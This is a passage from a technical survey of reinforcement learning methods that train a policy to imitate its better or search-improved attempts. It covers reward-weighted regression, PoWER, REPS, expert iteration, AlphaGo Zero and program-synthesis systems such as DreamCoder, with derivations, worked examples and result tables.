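$$\log J(\theta') = \log \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(y)\,r(y)}{q(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(y)\,r(y)}{q(y)}.$$

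The right-hand side is a lower bound on the log expected reward by Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The method raises this bound in two steps.

1. Weight the samples. With the policy still at $\theta$, the best choice is $q(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)/J(\theta)$. The fraction inside the logarithm then equals $J(\theta)$ for every output, so the two sides are equal.
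2. Imitate them. With $q$ held constant, only the term $\sum_y q(y)\log\pi_{\theta'}(y)$ depends on the new policy. Maximising it is maximum-likelihood fitting to the weighted samples.

If the averages are exact, the expected reward cannot fall, because the bound equals $\log J$ before the second step, that step cannot lower the bound, and $\log J$ is never below it. With averages estimated from a small batch, the update can still make the policy worse. With a binary reward, $q$ is the success-conditioned distribution $\pi^+$.

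For example, if actions A and B have rewards 0.2 and 0.8 and the policy chooses each half the time, the average reward is 0.5. One exact round gives A probability 0.2 and B probability 0.8, which raises the average to 0.68. In general, if the policy can represent any distribution, an exact round raises the average reward by the variance of the reward divided by its mean.

Under that formula, adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change which action is better, but B's probability then rises only from 50% to 51%. Negative rewards cannot serve as weights at all. Later methods mostly differ in how they turn rewards into usable weights and how far they let the policy move in one round. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the bound to language models, using it to analyse training on demonstrations.

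### Exponential weights and temperature

The common solution is to use the exponential weights introduced earlier. Here, each sample's weight is proportional to $e^{R/T}$, where $R$ is its return, the total reward of an attempt, and $T$ is the temperature. These weights are always positive, and adding a constant to every return leaves their proportions unchanged.

Suppose three attempts have returns 1, 2 and 3. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the returns are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A filter that keeps only the best attempt gives weights of 0, 0 and 1. Weights proportional to the returns themselves would be about 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50.

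| Temperature | Weight on return 1 | Weight on return 2 | Weight on return 3 | Weighted average return | Effective number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 2.13 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 2.58 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 2.85 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.99 | 1.0 |

Raising the temperature brings the method closer to copying everything equally, which would teach the policy nothing about what works, while lowering it brings the method closer to the top-one filter. The last column is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, a standard measure of how many equally weighted samples would be as informative. At low temperatures, the policy is in effect learning from a single attempt, which may have been lucky.

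With exponential weights, the bound also applies to the average of $e^{R/T}$ instead of the average return, and a policy can raise the first while lowering the second. Suppose one action always returns 2, while another returns 0 or 3.5 with equal chance. The safe action has the higher average return, 2 against 1.75, but at temperature 1 its weight is 7.4, while the gamble's weight averages 17.1, so the method shifts towards the gamble. This problem disappears if a given action in a given situation always has the same return, because any increasing transformation then leaves the best action unchanged.

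### Reward-weighted regression

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, used exponential weights to teach simulated robot arms. The engineer specifies how the hand should accelerate, and the controller has to find motor commands for the joints. The standard formula depends on an accurate physical model of the arm, and small errors in the model can make the system unstable, so Peters and Schaal wanted the arm to learn the commands without one. Many commands produce the same hand movement, so the reward favours the one closest to a default, such as a gentle pull towards a resting posture.

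The policy draws each command from a bell curve centred on a linear function of features of the situation. For such a policy, maximum likelihood is the same as least squares, so the imitation step is a weighted regression:

$$\theta = (\Phi^\top W \Phi)^{-1}\,\Phi^\top W Y.$$

Each row of $\Phi$ describes a situation, the matching row of $Y$ holds the command the arm tried there, and $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights. A computer can solve this directly, without a learning rate.

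Regression averages the commands it is fitted to, and the average of two good commands can be bad. Peters and Schaal therefore divided the arm's positions and speeds into small regions, each with its own linear controller. Within a small enough region, averaging several commands that produce the desired hand movement gives a command that also produces that movement.

They also made the temperature adjust automatically. Their update sets it to the weighted average of the samples' negated rewards. As the arm improves, this average falls, and the lower temperature makes the method more selective. In a toy problem with one situation variable and one action variable, this made learning four times as fast as with a constant temperature.

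Both arms started with random movements because learning from nothing was too slow. The three-joint arm then trained for about two hours and the seven-joint arm for about six. The three-joint arm traced a figure of eight accurately, with commands almost identical to those from the exact formula. The seven-joint arm followed its path almost as well, but its commands were further from the best ones. Peters and Schaal suggested that it needed more training and more careful tuning.

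### PoWER and whole movements

Reward-weighted regression scores each command immediately, but a swing or a throw succeeds or fails as a whole. In *Policy Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics*, Kober and Peters extended the bound to complete attempts. They showed that its gradient at the current policy is that of REINFORCE, and that maximising it directly gives an expectation-maximisation step. This step needs no learning rate, which can be hard to tune on a robot. Kober later named the shared framework "reward-weighted imitation" in a doctoral thesis. For language models, Song and colleagues report the matching result that REINFORCE with rewards between 0 and 1 fits the reward-weighted distribution.

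Kober and Peters called their algorithm PoWER, short for Policy learning by Weighting Exploration with the Returns. It goes back to plain weights, using the sum of the rewards from each moment to the end of the attempt. Its more important change is that the robot explores by adding noise to the parameters that shape the movement, so the noise depends on the robot's state. Earlier methods added fresh random noise to the action at every time step. Such noise tends to cancel out, makes the results more variable as the movement gets longer, and can damage the robot.

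In the simplest case, each attempt shifts one parameter by a random amount $\varepsilon_i$ and earns return $R_i$, and the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\sum_i R_i\,\varepsilon_i}{\sum_i R_i}.$$

If shifts of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 earn returns of 1, 2 and 3, the parameter rises by 0.15. PoWER also reuses earlier attempts, corrects their weights because an older policy produced them, and discards those whose corrected weight is very small.

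Kober and Peters compared five methods, with 20 runs of each. In one simulated task, the motor was too weak to lift a joint upright directly, so the arm first had to swing away from the target. PoWER performed best from about 50 attempts onwards and found a significantly better policy. On two reaching tasks, an extended version of reward-weighted regression did worse than every other method, including the plain policy gradient. That version is based on the same bound as PoWER, so the bound alone does not explain PoWER's success. Kober and Peters suggested that reward-weighted regression does not carry over well from immediate rewards to whole attempts.

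They then used PoWER to teach a real seven-joint arm ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. A person first moved the arm through an example, the arm imitated it, and PoWER then improved the movement. The methods that add independent noise at every step had proved too fragile for this task.

### Limiting the step

With exponential weights, the temperature has to suit the scale of the rewards. If every return is ten times as large, a temperature of 1 has the effect that 0.1 had before. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) solved this in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (REPS) by having the engineer choose a limit, $\varepsilon$, on how far the policy may move. REPS looks for the distribution with the highest expected reward whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data is at most $\varepsilon$.

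For a single decision, the problem is to maximise $\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)$ subject to $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) \le \varepsilon$. Charging a price $T$ for each unit of divergence and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/T}.$$

So the exponential weight follows from the limit on the step, and the temperature is the price at which the policy moves exactly as far as the limit allows. It is the value of $T$ that minimises

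$$T\varepsilon + T\log\sum_y \pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/T}.$$

In the example with returns 1, 2 and 3, a limit of 0.27 gives a temperature of about 1, and a limit of 0.66 gives about 0.5. If the returns were ten times as large, the first limit would give a temperature of about 10 and the same weights as before. A limit above 1.10, the logarithm of 3, would allow all the weight to go to the best attempt.

For tasks with many steps, REPS replaces the reward in the exponent with $r + V(s') - V(s)$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the action, and $V$ estimates how promising a situation is. An action therefore gets credit only for doing better than expected from $s$. Peters and colleagues expected the version of REPS for complete attempts to be equivalent to PoWER in the cases they considered.

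On three small test problems, averaged over 150 runs, REPS outperformed two policy-gradient methods. Its results in simulated table tennis were less consistent. The robot chose among many forehands, backhands and smashes, and earned a reward of 1 for each successful hit. Starting from a success rate of about 24%, it could settle too early at about 39%. With a better starting policy, it reached up to 59%. REPS limits how much the policy changes in each step but not over many steps, so the policy can still lose useful strokes before it has tried them enough.

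### Advantages and old data

Advantage-weighted regression, from 2019, applies the same weighted imitation to neural networks. It weights each action by $e^{A/T}$, where the advantage $A$ is the return after the action minus the average return from that situation, and $T$ is a temperature. Suppose one action earns 3 in a situation that usually yields 4, and another earns 1 in a situation that usually yields 0. At $T = 1$, weighting by return would give the first action 88% of the weight, while weighting by advantage gives 88% to the second, which was the better choice for its situation.

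The method learns from a stored buffer of past experience and keeps the new policy close to the whole mixture of old policies. This makes better use of each sample but can slow learning. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, tested it on a simulated running robot with buffers of 20,000 to 500,000 steps, and its performance fell significantly as the buffer grew. They attribute this to a larger buffer keeping the policy closer to older behaviour. They also note that without the exponential weights the method could never learn the best policy, since it would only copy its past behaviour.

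These methods are a borderline case of filter-and-imitate training because many of their samples come from earlier policies. PoWER corrects for the age of its samples, while advantage-weighted regression imitates the better samples from all of these policies without such a correction.

### Learning from bad attempts

Some related methods return to a hard cutoff, imitating only the good attempts and learning nothing from the bad ones. Filtered behaviour cloning filters a set of recorded attempts and imitates the ones it keeps, doing each step only once. Self-imitation learning, from 2018, has the system imitate its own best past attempts.

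Reward-conditioned policies learn from all the attempts. Kumar and colleagues trained a policy $\pi(a \mid s, Z)$, which takes a desired return $Z$ as an extra input. After each attempt, the program labels every action with the return that followed and trains the network on the labeled actions. Even a poor attempt is useful, because it is a correct example of how to get a low return. To use the policy, the program sets $Z$ to a high value.

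Given three attempts with returns of 1, 2 and 3, a filter that keeps only the best learns from one attempt, while the conditioned policy learns from all three. When data is limited, what the network learns from poor attempts can help it produce good ones, because it uses the same parameters for every target return. It may even generalise to returns above any it has seen. But with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the policy for $Z = 3$ would match one trained only on attempts that returned 3.

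Kumar and colleagues derived the method from the same limit on the step as REPS. The best distribution over attempts and returns is the old one multiplied by $e^{Z/T}$, and this splits into two parts:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{attempt} \mid Z) = p_{\text{old}}(\text{attempt} \mid Z), \qquad p_{\text{new}}(Z) \propto p_{\text{old}}(Z)\,e^{Z/T}.$$

Training therefore needs no weights, and the exponential affects only the choice of target. In the example, choosing the targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 would give the same distribution over attempts as exponential weighting.

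On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, the version that conditions on advantage scored 238. Upside-down reinforcement learning, a similar method that Schmidhuber published at about the same time, had a reported score of about 150. Multiplying the target into each layer of the network worked better than adding it as one more input, because the network's output then had to depend on it.

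Other results suggest that keeping the bad samples did not help much by itself. Conditioning on the return alone did only about as well as reward-weighted regression. When Kumar and colleagues put exponential weights back into training, both versions of their method improved substantially, and the advantage version matched advantage-weighted regression. On fixed datasets of a million steps from a mediocre policy, conditioning on advantage beat that policy, but conditioning on return did no better than copying it. A conditioned policy can improve beyond its data only by generalising correctly to higher targets or finding better behaviour by chance.

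### A 2026 robotics textbook

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, covers these methods in its chapter on imitation learning. The preceding chapter, on reinforcement learning, teaches value functions, policy gradients and learned models. Placing the methods under imitation learning suits robotics practice, where a robot may have plenty of recorded data but little opportunity for trial and error. The textbook calls the family "reinforcement learning via supervised learning" and presents three ways to learn from demonstrations of mixed quality: keep the top $k$% by return, weight each action by its advantage, or condition the policy on a goal or a desired return. For conditioning, it emphasizes goals, such as a position for a robot's hand, because one policy can then serve many tasks.

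Gammelli and colleagues introduce the approach as "recent work" and cite a paper from 2021, although weighting imitation by reward goes back at least to Dayan and Hinton. Their formula for advantage weighting also differs from the 2019 method. It multiplies each action's log-likelihood by the advantage itself, with no exponential:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\right].$$

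For advantages of −1, 0 and 1, exponential weights at temperature 1 are again 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The textbook's weights are −1, 0 and 1, so an average action has no effect on training and a below-average one becomes less probable. This is a policy-gradient update applied to recorded data, and it violates the requirement that weights be nonnegative. It can also be unstable on a fixed dataset, because the loss falls without limit as the probability of a below-average action approaches zero.

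## Game-playing programs that imitate their own search

The methods described so far improve a policy by training it to imitate the better of its own attempts. A game-playing program can also use the rules of the game to simulate several moves from any position and compare the results before choosing one. A policy trained to imitate these choices is learning from a stronger player than the policy alone.

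### Policy iteration

The idea goes back to policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates two steps. Evaluation works out $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the current policy $\pi$ from then on. Improvement then switches to the best action in every situation:

$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The new policy is at least as good as the old one everywhere, and better somewhere unless the old one was already optimal.

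Suppose a traveller reaches a junction where going left gives a reward of 5 and going right leads to a second junction. There, left gives 0 and right gives 10. The current policy always goes left. In the first round, going right at the first junction is worth 0, because the policy would then go left at the second. But the policy switches to right at the second junction. In the second round, going right at the first junction is worth 10, so the policy switches to right there too. Each round changes one decision at a time, assuming all later decisions stay as they were.

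For large problems, no computer can store a value for every situation. Researchers usually fitted an approximate value function instead, which sometimes worked badly. Lagoudakis and Parr, computer scientists at Duke University, noted that adding features to such a function could make the resulting policy surprisingly worse.

### Labelling situations by simulated play

In 2003 two groups removed the value function and trained a classifier instead. Both methods, now called classification-based policy iteration, follow the same steps:

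1. Choose a sample of situations.
2. In each one, simulate every available action, follow the current policy afterwards, and average the results. Each simulated continuation is called a rollout.
3. Record which action did best.
4. Train a classifier to predict the best action from the situation. The classifier is the new policy.

Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers*, labelled an action as best only if a statistical test showed that it was clearly better than the others. If some actions were clearly bad, the classifier learned to avoid them, and if all seemed equally good, the situation produced no training example. Starting from a random policy, the program learned to balance a simulated pendulum in one or two rounds with about 200 situations. Learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target a kilometre away took about 5,000 situations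 when they were spread evenly over the possibilities, but only 1,000 when they were ones the improved policy would visit.

In *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias* (2003), Fern, Yoon and Givan worked on planning puzzles such as rearranging stacks of blocks. They kept the estimated value of every action, so the learner could accept a small mistake in one situation to avoid a large one in another. Starting from hand-written rules that solved 30% of ten-block problems, their program soon solved all of them. With 30 blocks, a learned policy solved 99% of problems, while FF, a leading general-purpose planner, solved 14%. Gabillon and colleagues later used labels similarly weighted by the size of each mistake in Tetris.

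Fern and colleagues warn that the starting policy must occasionally reach a goal, or a rule of thumb must estimate the distance to it. Otherwise the rollouts contain no information about which action is better. Plain filtering has the same problem when the pass rate is zero.

Each paper mentions the other group's work as a similar approach, and Lagoudakis and Parr thank Alan Fern for an observation about which situations to sample.

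Picking the best action can be much faster than reweighting actions by their success. With the two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out differ by one percentage point, success conditioning needed about 230 rounds. Policy iteration switches completely to the better arm in one round if it knows which arm that is. But finding out can take many plays, since the expected gap between the arms' observed success rates reaches two standard errors only after about 20,000 plays of each.

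### Copying a slow search on Atari games

Monte Carlo tree search looks for improvements at many decisions, not just one as a rollout does. It runs thousands of simulated games from the current position and builds a tree of the positions they pass through, with statistics for each. Later simulations more often choose moves that have done well for the player making them, so the search gradually concentrates on strong lines of play.

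Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, trained a neural network to imitate this search. On Atari video games, the search scored far better than any learned player, but it took seconds to choose a move and needed access to the emulator's internal state. Guo and colleagues had the search play 800 games of each title, which took a few days per title, and trained the network to predict its moves from the last four screen images. The network chose a move in a ten-thousandth of a second.

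A network that copies another player makes mistakes, which lead it into situations that player never reached. To correct for this, Guo and colleagues let the partly trained network play some of the games while the search supplied the move it would have chosen at each point. This is an instance of DAgger, a general imitation-learning method introduced in 2011. The table compares the resulting network's average scores with those of the search and of DQN, the best learned player at the time.

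| Game | DQN | Network copying the search | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Q\*bert | 1,952 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 670 | 2,354 |

The network beat DQN in six of the seven games, but its average score was below that of its teacher, the search, in all seven. The search never used the network, so the teacher stayed the same throughout and limited what the network could learn.

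### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, removed that limit by putting the trained network back into the search. They called the method expert iteration. The expert is a tree search and the apprentice is a neural network, which they compare to slow reasoning and fast intuition in people. One round goes as follows:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
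2. The expert searches from each position and produces a training target.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the targets.
4. The new apprentice guides the search, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones. They used a 9×9 board and 10,000 simulations per move. At each point in the tree, a standard search picks the move with the highest value of

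$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts the simulations that have tried move $a$ in position $s$, $n(s)$ counts all the simulations that have reached $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the total reward from the simulations that tried $a$. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried. To guide the search, Anthony and colleagues added a bonus based on the apprentice's probability for the move:

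$$w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}, \qquad w = 100.$$

If the apprentice gives a move probability 0.3, the move's bonus is 15 after one visit and 0.03 after 999. The search therefore starts with the moves the apprentice favors and depends more on the simulated results as visits accumulate.

The obvious target is the move the expert chose, which Guo and colleagues had used. Anthony and colleagues instead trained the apprentice on the share of simulations that went to each move:

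$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Suppose the search tries move A 5,100 times, B 4,800 times and all the others 100 times. The chosen-move target is 1 for A and 0 for B, although the search found them nearly equal. The visit shares are 0.51 and 0.48, so the apprentice is penalized little for confusing A with B and a lot for playing something else. In a test with 100,000 positions, networks trained on the two targets predicted the expert's move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%. But the network trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, a rating lead that means winning about 57% of games.

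Trained on more data, this network played about as well as the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the network was used to guide the search, the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games, even though evaluating the network halved the search's speed. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

Anthony and colleagues then compared expert iteration with the REINFORCE training used in the first version of the Go program AlphaGo, starting both from the same network. For the same number of network evaluations, expert iteration produced stronger policies, and its results varied little between runs. It did better still when the expert was updated after smaller batches and the apprentice kept training on earlier batches.

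A longer run also used a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the search didn't need to look as far ahead. Later apprentices in this run, playing without search, comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training, a result that would have been harder to achieve with a fixed teacher.

The finished program played MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program that relies on hand-built theorem proving. It won 75.3% of games when both used 10,000 simulations per move and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. A newer version, MoHex 2.0, was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board, but Anthony and colleagues could not obtain it.

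### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero applied the same loop to Go on a far larger scale. In the terms of expert iteration, the apprentice is a single network that outputs both move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$, its prediction of the winner. The expert is a tree search with 1,600 simulations per move. Training started from random weights and used no human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

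The search prefers moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the value immediately, so there are no rollouts. The target for each move depends on its visit count $N(s,a)$:

$$\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}.$$

As with exponential weights, a lower temperature $\tau$ makes the target more selective. If three moves have 1,200, 300 and 100 visits, their target probabilities at $\tau = 1$ are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. At $\tau = 0.5$ they are 0.94, 0.06 and 0.01, and as $\tau$ approaches zero all the weight goes to the most-visited move.

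The search plays both sides of each training game, and the network then learns from every position by reducing

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The first term trains the value, the second imitates the search, and the third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The imitation term does not depend on who won. A filter on complete games would discard the loser's moves, but here the network copies the search's choices from lost games as well as won ones.

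AlphaGo Zero also needs protection against premature convergence. The program mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search may try any move. It also filters whole networks. A new network must win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it can generate training games.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days reached these ratings:

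| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search on 176 graphics processors. Adding search raised its rating by more than 2,000 points, so even after 40 days of training, the network was still much weaker than the search it imitated.

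Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves more accurately than the self-taught network (54% against 49%), but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Each round of self-play gave the self-taught network stronger games to learn from, while the quality of the human games was fixed.

### Dates and citations

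Anthony and colleagues first posted their paper in May 2017, and *Nature* published the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), on 19 October. In a later revision of their paper, they describe AlphaGo Zero as an "independently developed" version of expert iteration and explain that DeepMind had already submitted its paper when their original came out. They had their value networks ready before the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared but published them afterwards.

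AlphaGo Master supports this account. It used the same training algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, so DeepMind was using the loop at least four months before the first paper on expert iteration.

The AlphaGo Zero paper does not cite Anthony and colleagues. It names Lagoudakis and Parr's *Reinforcement Learning as Classification* (2003) as a precursor, because AlphaGo Zero's imitation target becomes a best-action label as the temperature approaches zero. It also discusses the work of Guo and colleagues, noting that their search was fixed and did not use the trained network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) extended the method to other games as AlphaZero, and cited Anthony and colleagues. AlphaZero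 dropped the 55% test and continually updated one network. In a 100-game chess match against the leading program Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72.

Anthony and colleagues mention policy iteration and compare their method with that of Guo and colleagues, but they cite neither of the 2003 methods.

### Why search can be a better teacher than filtering

A plain filter can only choose among attempts that the policy makes. Suppose the traveller's policy turns right with probability 1% at each junction. It reaches the payoff of 10 once in 10,000 attempts, and with ten such decisions in a row it would succeed once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A search that tries both turns at both junctions finds the 10 immediately. For longer sequences, it can build a good line of play one decision at a time, provided it can identify promising positions along the way. The policy might never have produced that line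 by chance.

Search also corrects for weak opponents. Suppose move A wins unless the opponent finds one particular reply, which the current policy plays 10% of the time, while move B wins 60% of the time against any reply. In self-play, A wins 90% of games. If the policy started by choosing A and B equally often, success conditioning would raise A's share to 60%. Simple rollouts would label A the best move. A tree search also improves the opponent's replies, so it finds the refutation, simulates it more often, and shifts its visits to B. Anthony and colleagues give this as the reason expert iteration did not overfit to its current opponent.

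This advantage depends on the program being able to return to a position and try something else, which a simulator allows and a physical robot usually does not. The search must also be practical with the available computing power. Even in Hex, expert iteration spent most of its running time producing the expert's moves.

The evaluations also have to be informative. If every continuation fails and the value network has learned nothing, all moves look equally good. The visit counts then mostly reflect the network's own move probabilities and the exploration rule, so imitating them teaches the network little. The gain also shrinks as the apprentice improves, if the search can no longer find a better move than the network's first choice.

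Text generation meets the first condition easily, since a program can return to any point in an answer and continue differently. Judging an unfinished answer is harder. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) labelled individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems by sampling many completions from each step and checking how often they reached the right answer. These completions are rollouts in the 2003 sense, and each one requires generating the rest of the solution.

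If a program does not evaluate unfinished answers, its search reduces to sampling complete answers and keeping the good ones. The program then learns to imitate the success-conditioned distribution, so the method is plain filtering.

### Expert iteration without a tree

The meaning of "expert iteration" widened in this direction. An early step was *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), which described online planning and expert iteration without search trees.

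Language-model versions of expert iteration often dropped the planning as well. Havrilla and colleagues credit the method to Anthony and colleagues, but the version Havrilla's group used has no search beyond repeated sampling. They drew 96 answers to each training question, removed the wrong and duplicate ones, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated the process. They also applied the name "expert iteration" to a class of methods that fine-tune on high-scoring answers, including ReST and reward-ranked fine-tuning.

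Calling the filtered samples an expert is somewhat justified, because the filter can check answers against a key, which makes the model plus the filter more accurate on training questions than the model alone. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, 96 attempts have a 62% chance of including a correct answer. But AlphaGo Zero can use its search in real matches as well as in training, whereas a model can't use the filter on a new question that has no key.

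The filtered expert also stays close to what the model could already do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two rounds raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41% to 48%, after which it stopped improving. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, did slightly worse, reaching 44% to 46% in most versions, depending on the reward. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that neither method explored far beyond the kinds of solution the model had produced before reinforcement learning.

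The older meaning of "expert iteration" is still used alongside the newer one. *Towards Self-Improving Language Models for Code Generation* applies the term to a system in which a search guided by a neural network finds solutions to programming problems, and a language model trains on them without any human-written code.

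## Program synthesis and theorem proving

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of programs, often from a few examples of what the program should do. Automated theorem proving is the search for proofs in a formal language, which lets a computer check every step. Both fields suit filter-and-imitate training because a computer can run a program or check a proof without human help, which makes the filter easy to apply and usually exact. The difficulty is finding programs or proofs that pass. A language with eight one-character commands has about $10^{90}$ programs of 100 characters, and an untrained policy may try millions of them without a success.

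### Libraries built from solved tasks

Dechter, Malmaud and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Learning via Modular Concept Discovery*, asked how a system can learn if it starts with almost no knowledge and each attempt only passes or fails. Their exploration-compression algorithm works on many related tasks at once. It has a library of functions, each with a probability, and the probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its parts. One round goes as follows:

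1. List the $N$ most probable programs under the current library.
2. Test them on every task and keep those that solve one.
3. Choose a solution for each solved task so that the chosen solutions share as many parts as possible.
4. Turn repeated parts into new library functions, and set each function's probability by how often the solutions used it when they could have.

Sharing parts favours general ideas over one-off answers. Suppose the tasks are to produce the squares of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. A program can multiply each number by itself or apply a squaring function to it. For one task, direct multiplication needs fewer distinct parts, 4 rather than 7. But each further task adds three parts to the direct solutions and only two to those that use the squaring function, so by the fifth task the squaring function needs fewer parts in total, 15 rather than 16.

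Dechter and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 polynomials, such as $3x^2 + 2x + 5$, with a starting library of little more than 0, 1, addition and multiplication. The 150,000 most probable programs under that library solved 27 of the tasks, but fifteen rounds of 10,000 programs each, the same total, solved nearly all of them.

This is a loose version of the loop. The algorithm lists the most probable programs instead of drawing them at random, and two correct programs can get different weights because one shares more parts with other solutions. Refitting also changes what the model can easily express, since a new library function makes some long programs short, whereas the cross-entropy method only changes the parameters of a fixed family of distributions.

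DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) described in *DreamCoder*, adds a neural network that looks at a task and guides the search. The library $L$ gives each program $\rho$ a probability $P[\rho \mid L]$ that doesn't depend on the task, and the network gives it a probability $Q(\rho \mid x)$ for a particular task $x$. Each cycle has three phases:

- **Wake.** For each task, the system tries programs in order of their probability under $Q$. It keeps up to five solutions with the highest $P[x \mid \rho]\,P[\rho \mid L]$. For tasks given as inputs and outputs, the first factor is 1 if the program solves the task and 0 if not, and the second favours short programs.
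- **Abstraction.** The system rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms, looks for shared pieces, and adds a piece to the library if that shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
- **Dreaming.** The network trains to predict solutions from tasks. Half of the examples are tasks solved while awake, and half are tasks that the system invents.

The library speeds up the search by shortening programs, and the network does so by reducing the number of plausible functions at each point. Ellis and colleagues note that the difficulty of a search grows roughly as that number raised to the power of the program's length. With ten functions, a program of six calls has a million possibilities. Adding five functions that shorten the program to three calls reduces this to $15^3$, or 3,375. If the network then rules out all but five functions at each point, 125 possibilities remain.

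In DreamCoder's original language, its program for sorting a list takes 32 function calls, and brute-force search would need more than $10^{72}$ years to find it. With the learned library, the program takes five calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes. Of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% after. Versions without library learning or without the network solved fewer new tasks.

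### The best program for each question

In *Neural Symbolic Machines*, Liang, Berant and colleagues (2016) trained a network to turn questions into short programs that query Freebase, a large database of facts. The training data included the answer to each question but not the program. The reward was the F1 score, which combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that the program returned.

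They called their version of the loop iterative maximum likelihood. For each question, the network produces up to 100 likely programs by beam search, which repeatedly extends the most probable partial programs. The system stores the best program found in any round so far, preferring the shorter of two with equal rewards. The network then trains to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x \log P_\theta\big(a^{\text{best}}(x) \mid x\big),$$

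where $a^{\text{best}}(x)$ is the stored program for question $x$. A question with no rewarded program drops out of the sum. The process usually settled after five to eight rounds.

Liang and colleagues compare iterative maximum likelihood to a "hard" form of expectation-maximisation. Unlike Dayan and Hinton's version, it gives all the weight for each question to one program, which greatly increases the influence of rare programs on training. If a correct program has probability 0.001, REINFORCE multiplies its contribution to the expected update by 0.001, while iterative maximum likelihood gives it full weight as soon as the search finds it.

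On validation questions, REINFORCE reached an average F1 of 47.8 and iterative maximum likelihood reached 60.1. With imitation alone, the network never trained on complete wrong programs and often confused related concepts such as parents, siblings and children. The best result, 67.2, came from running REINFORCE while always giving the stored program at least a tenth of the weight.

### A running list of the best programs

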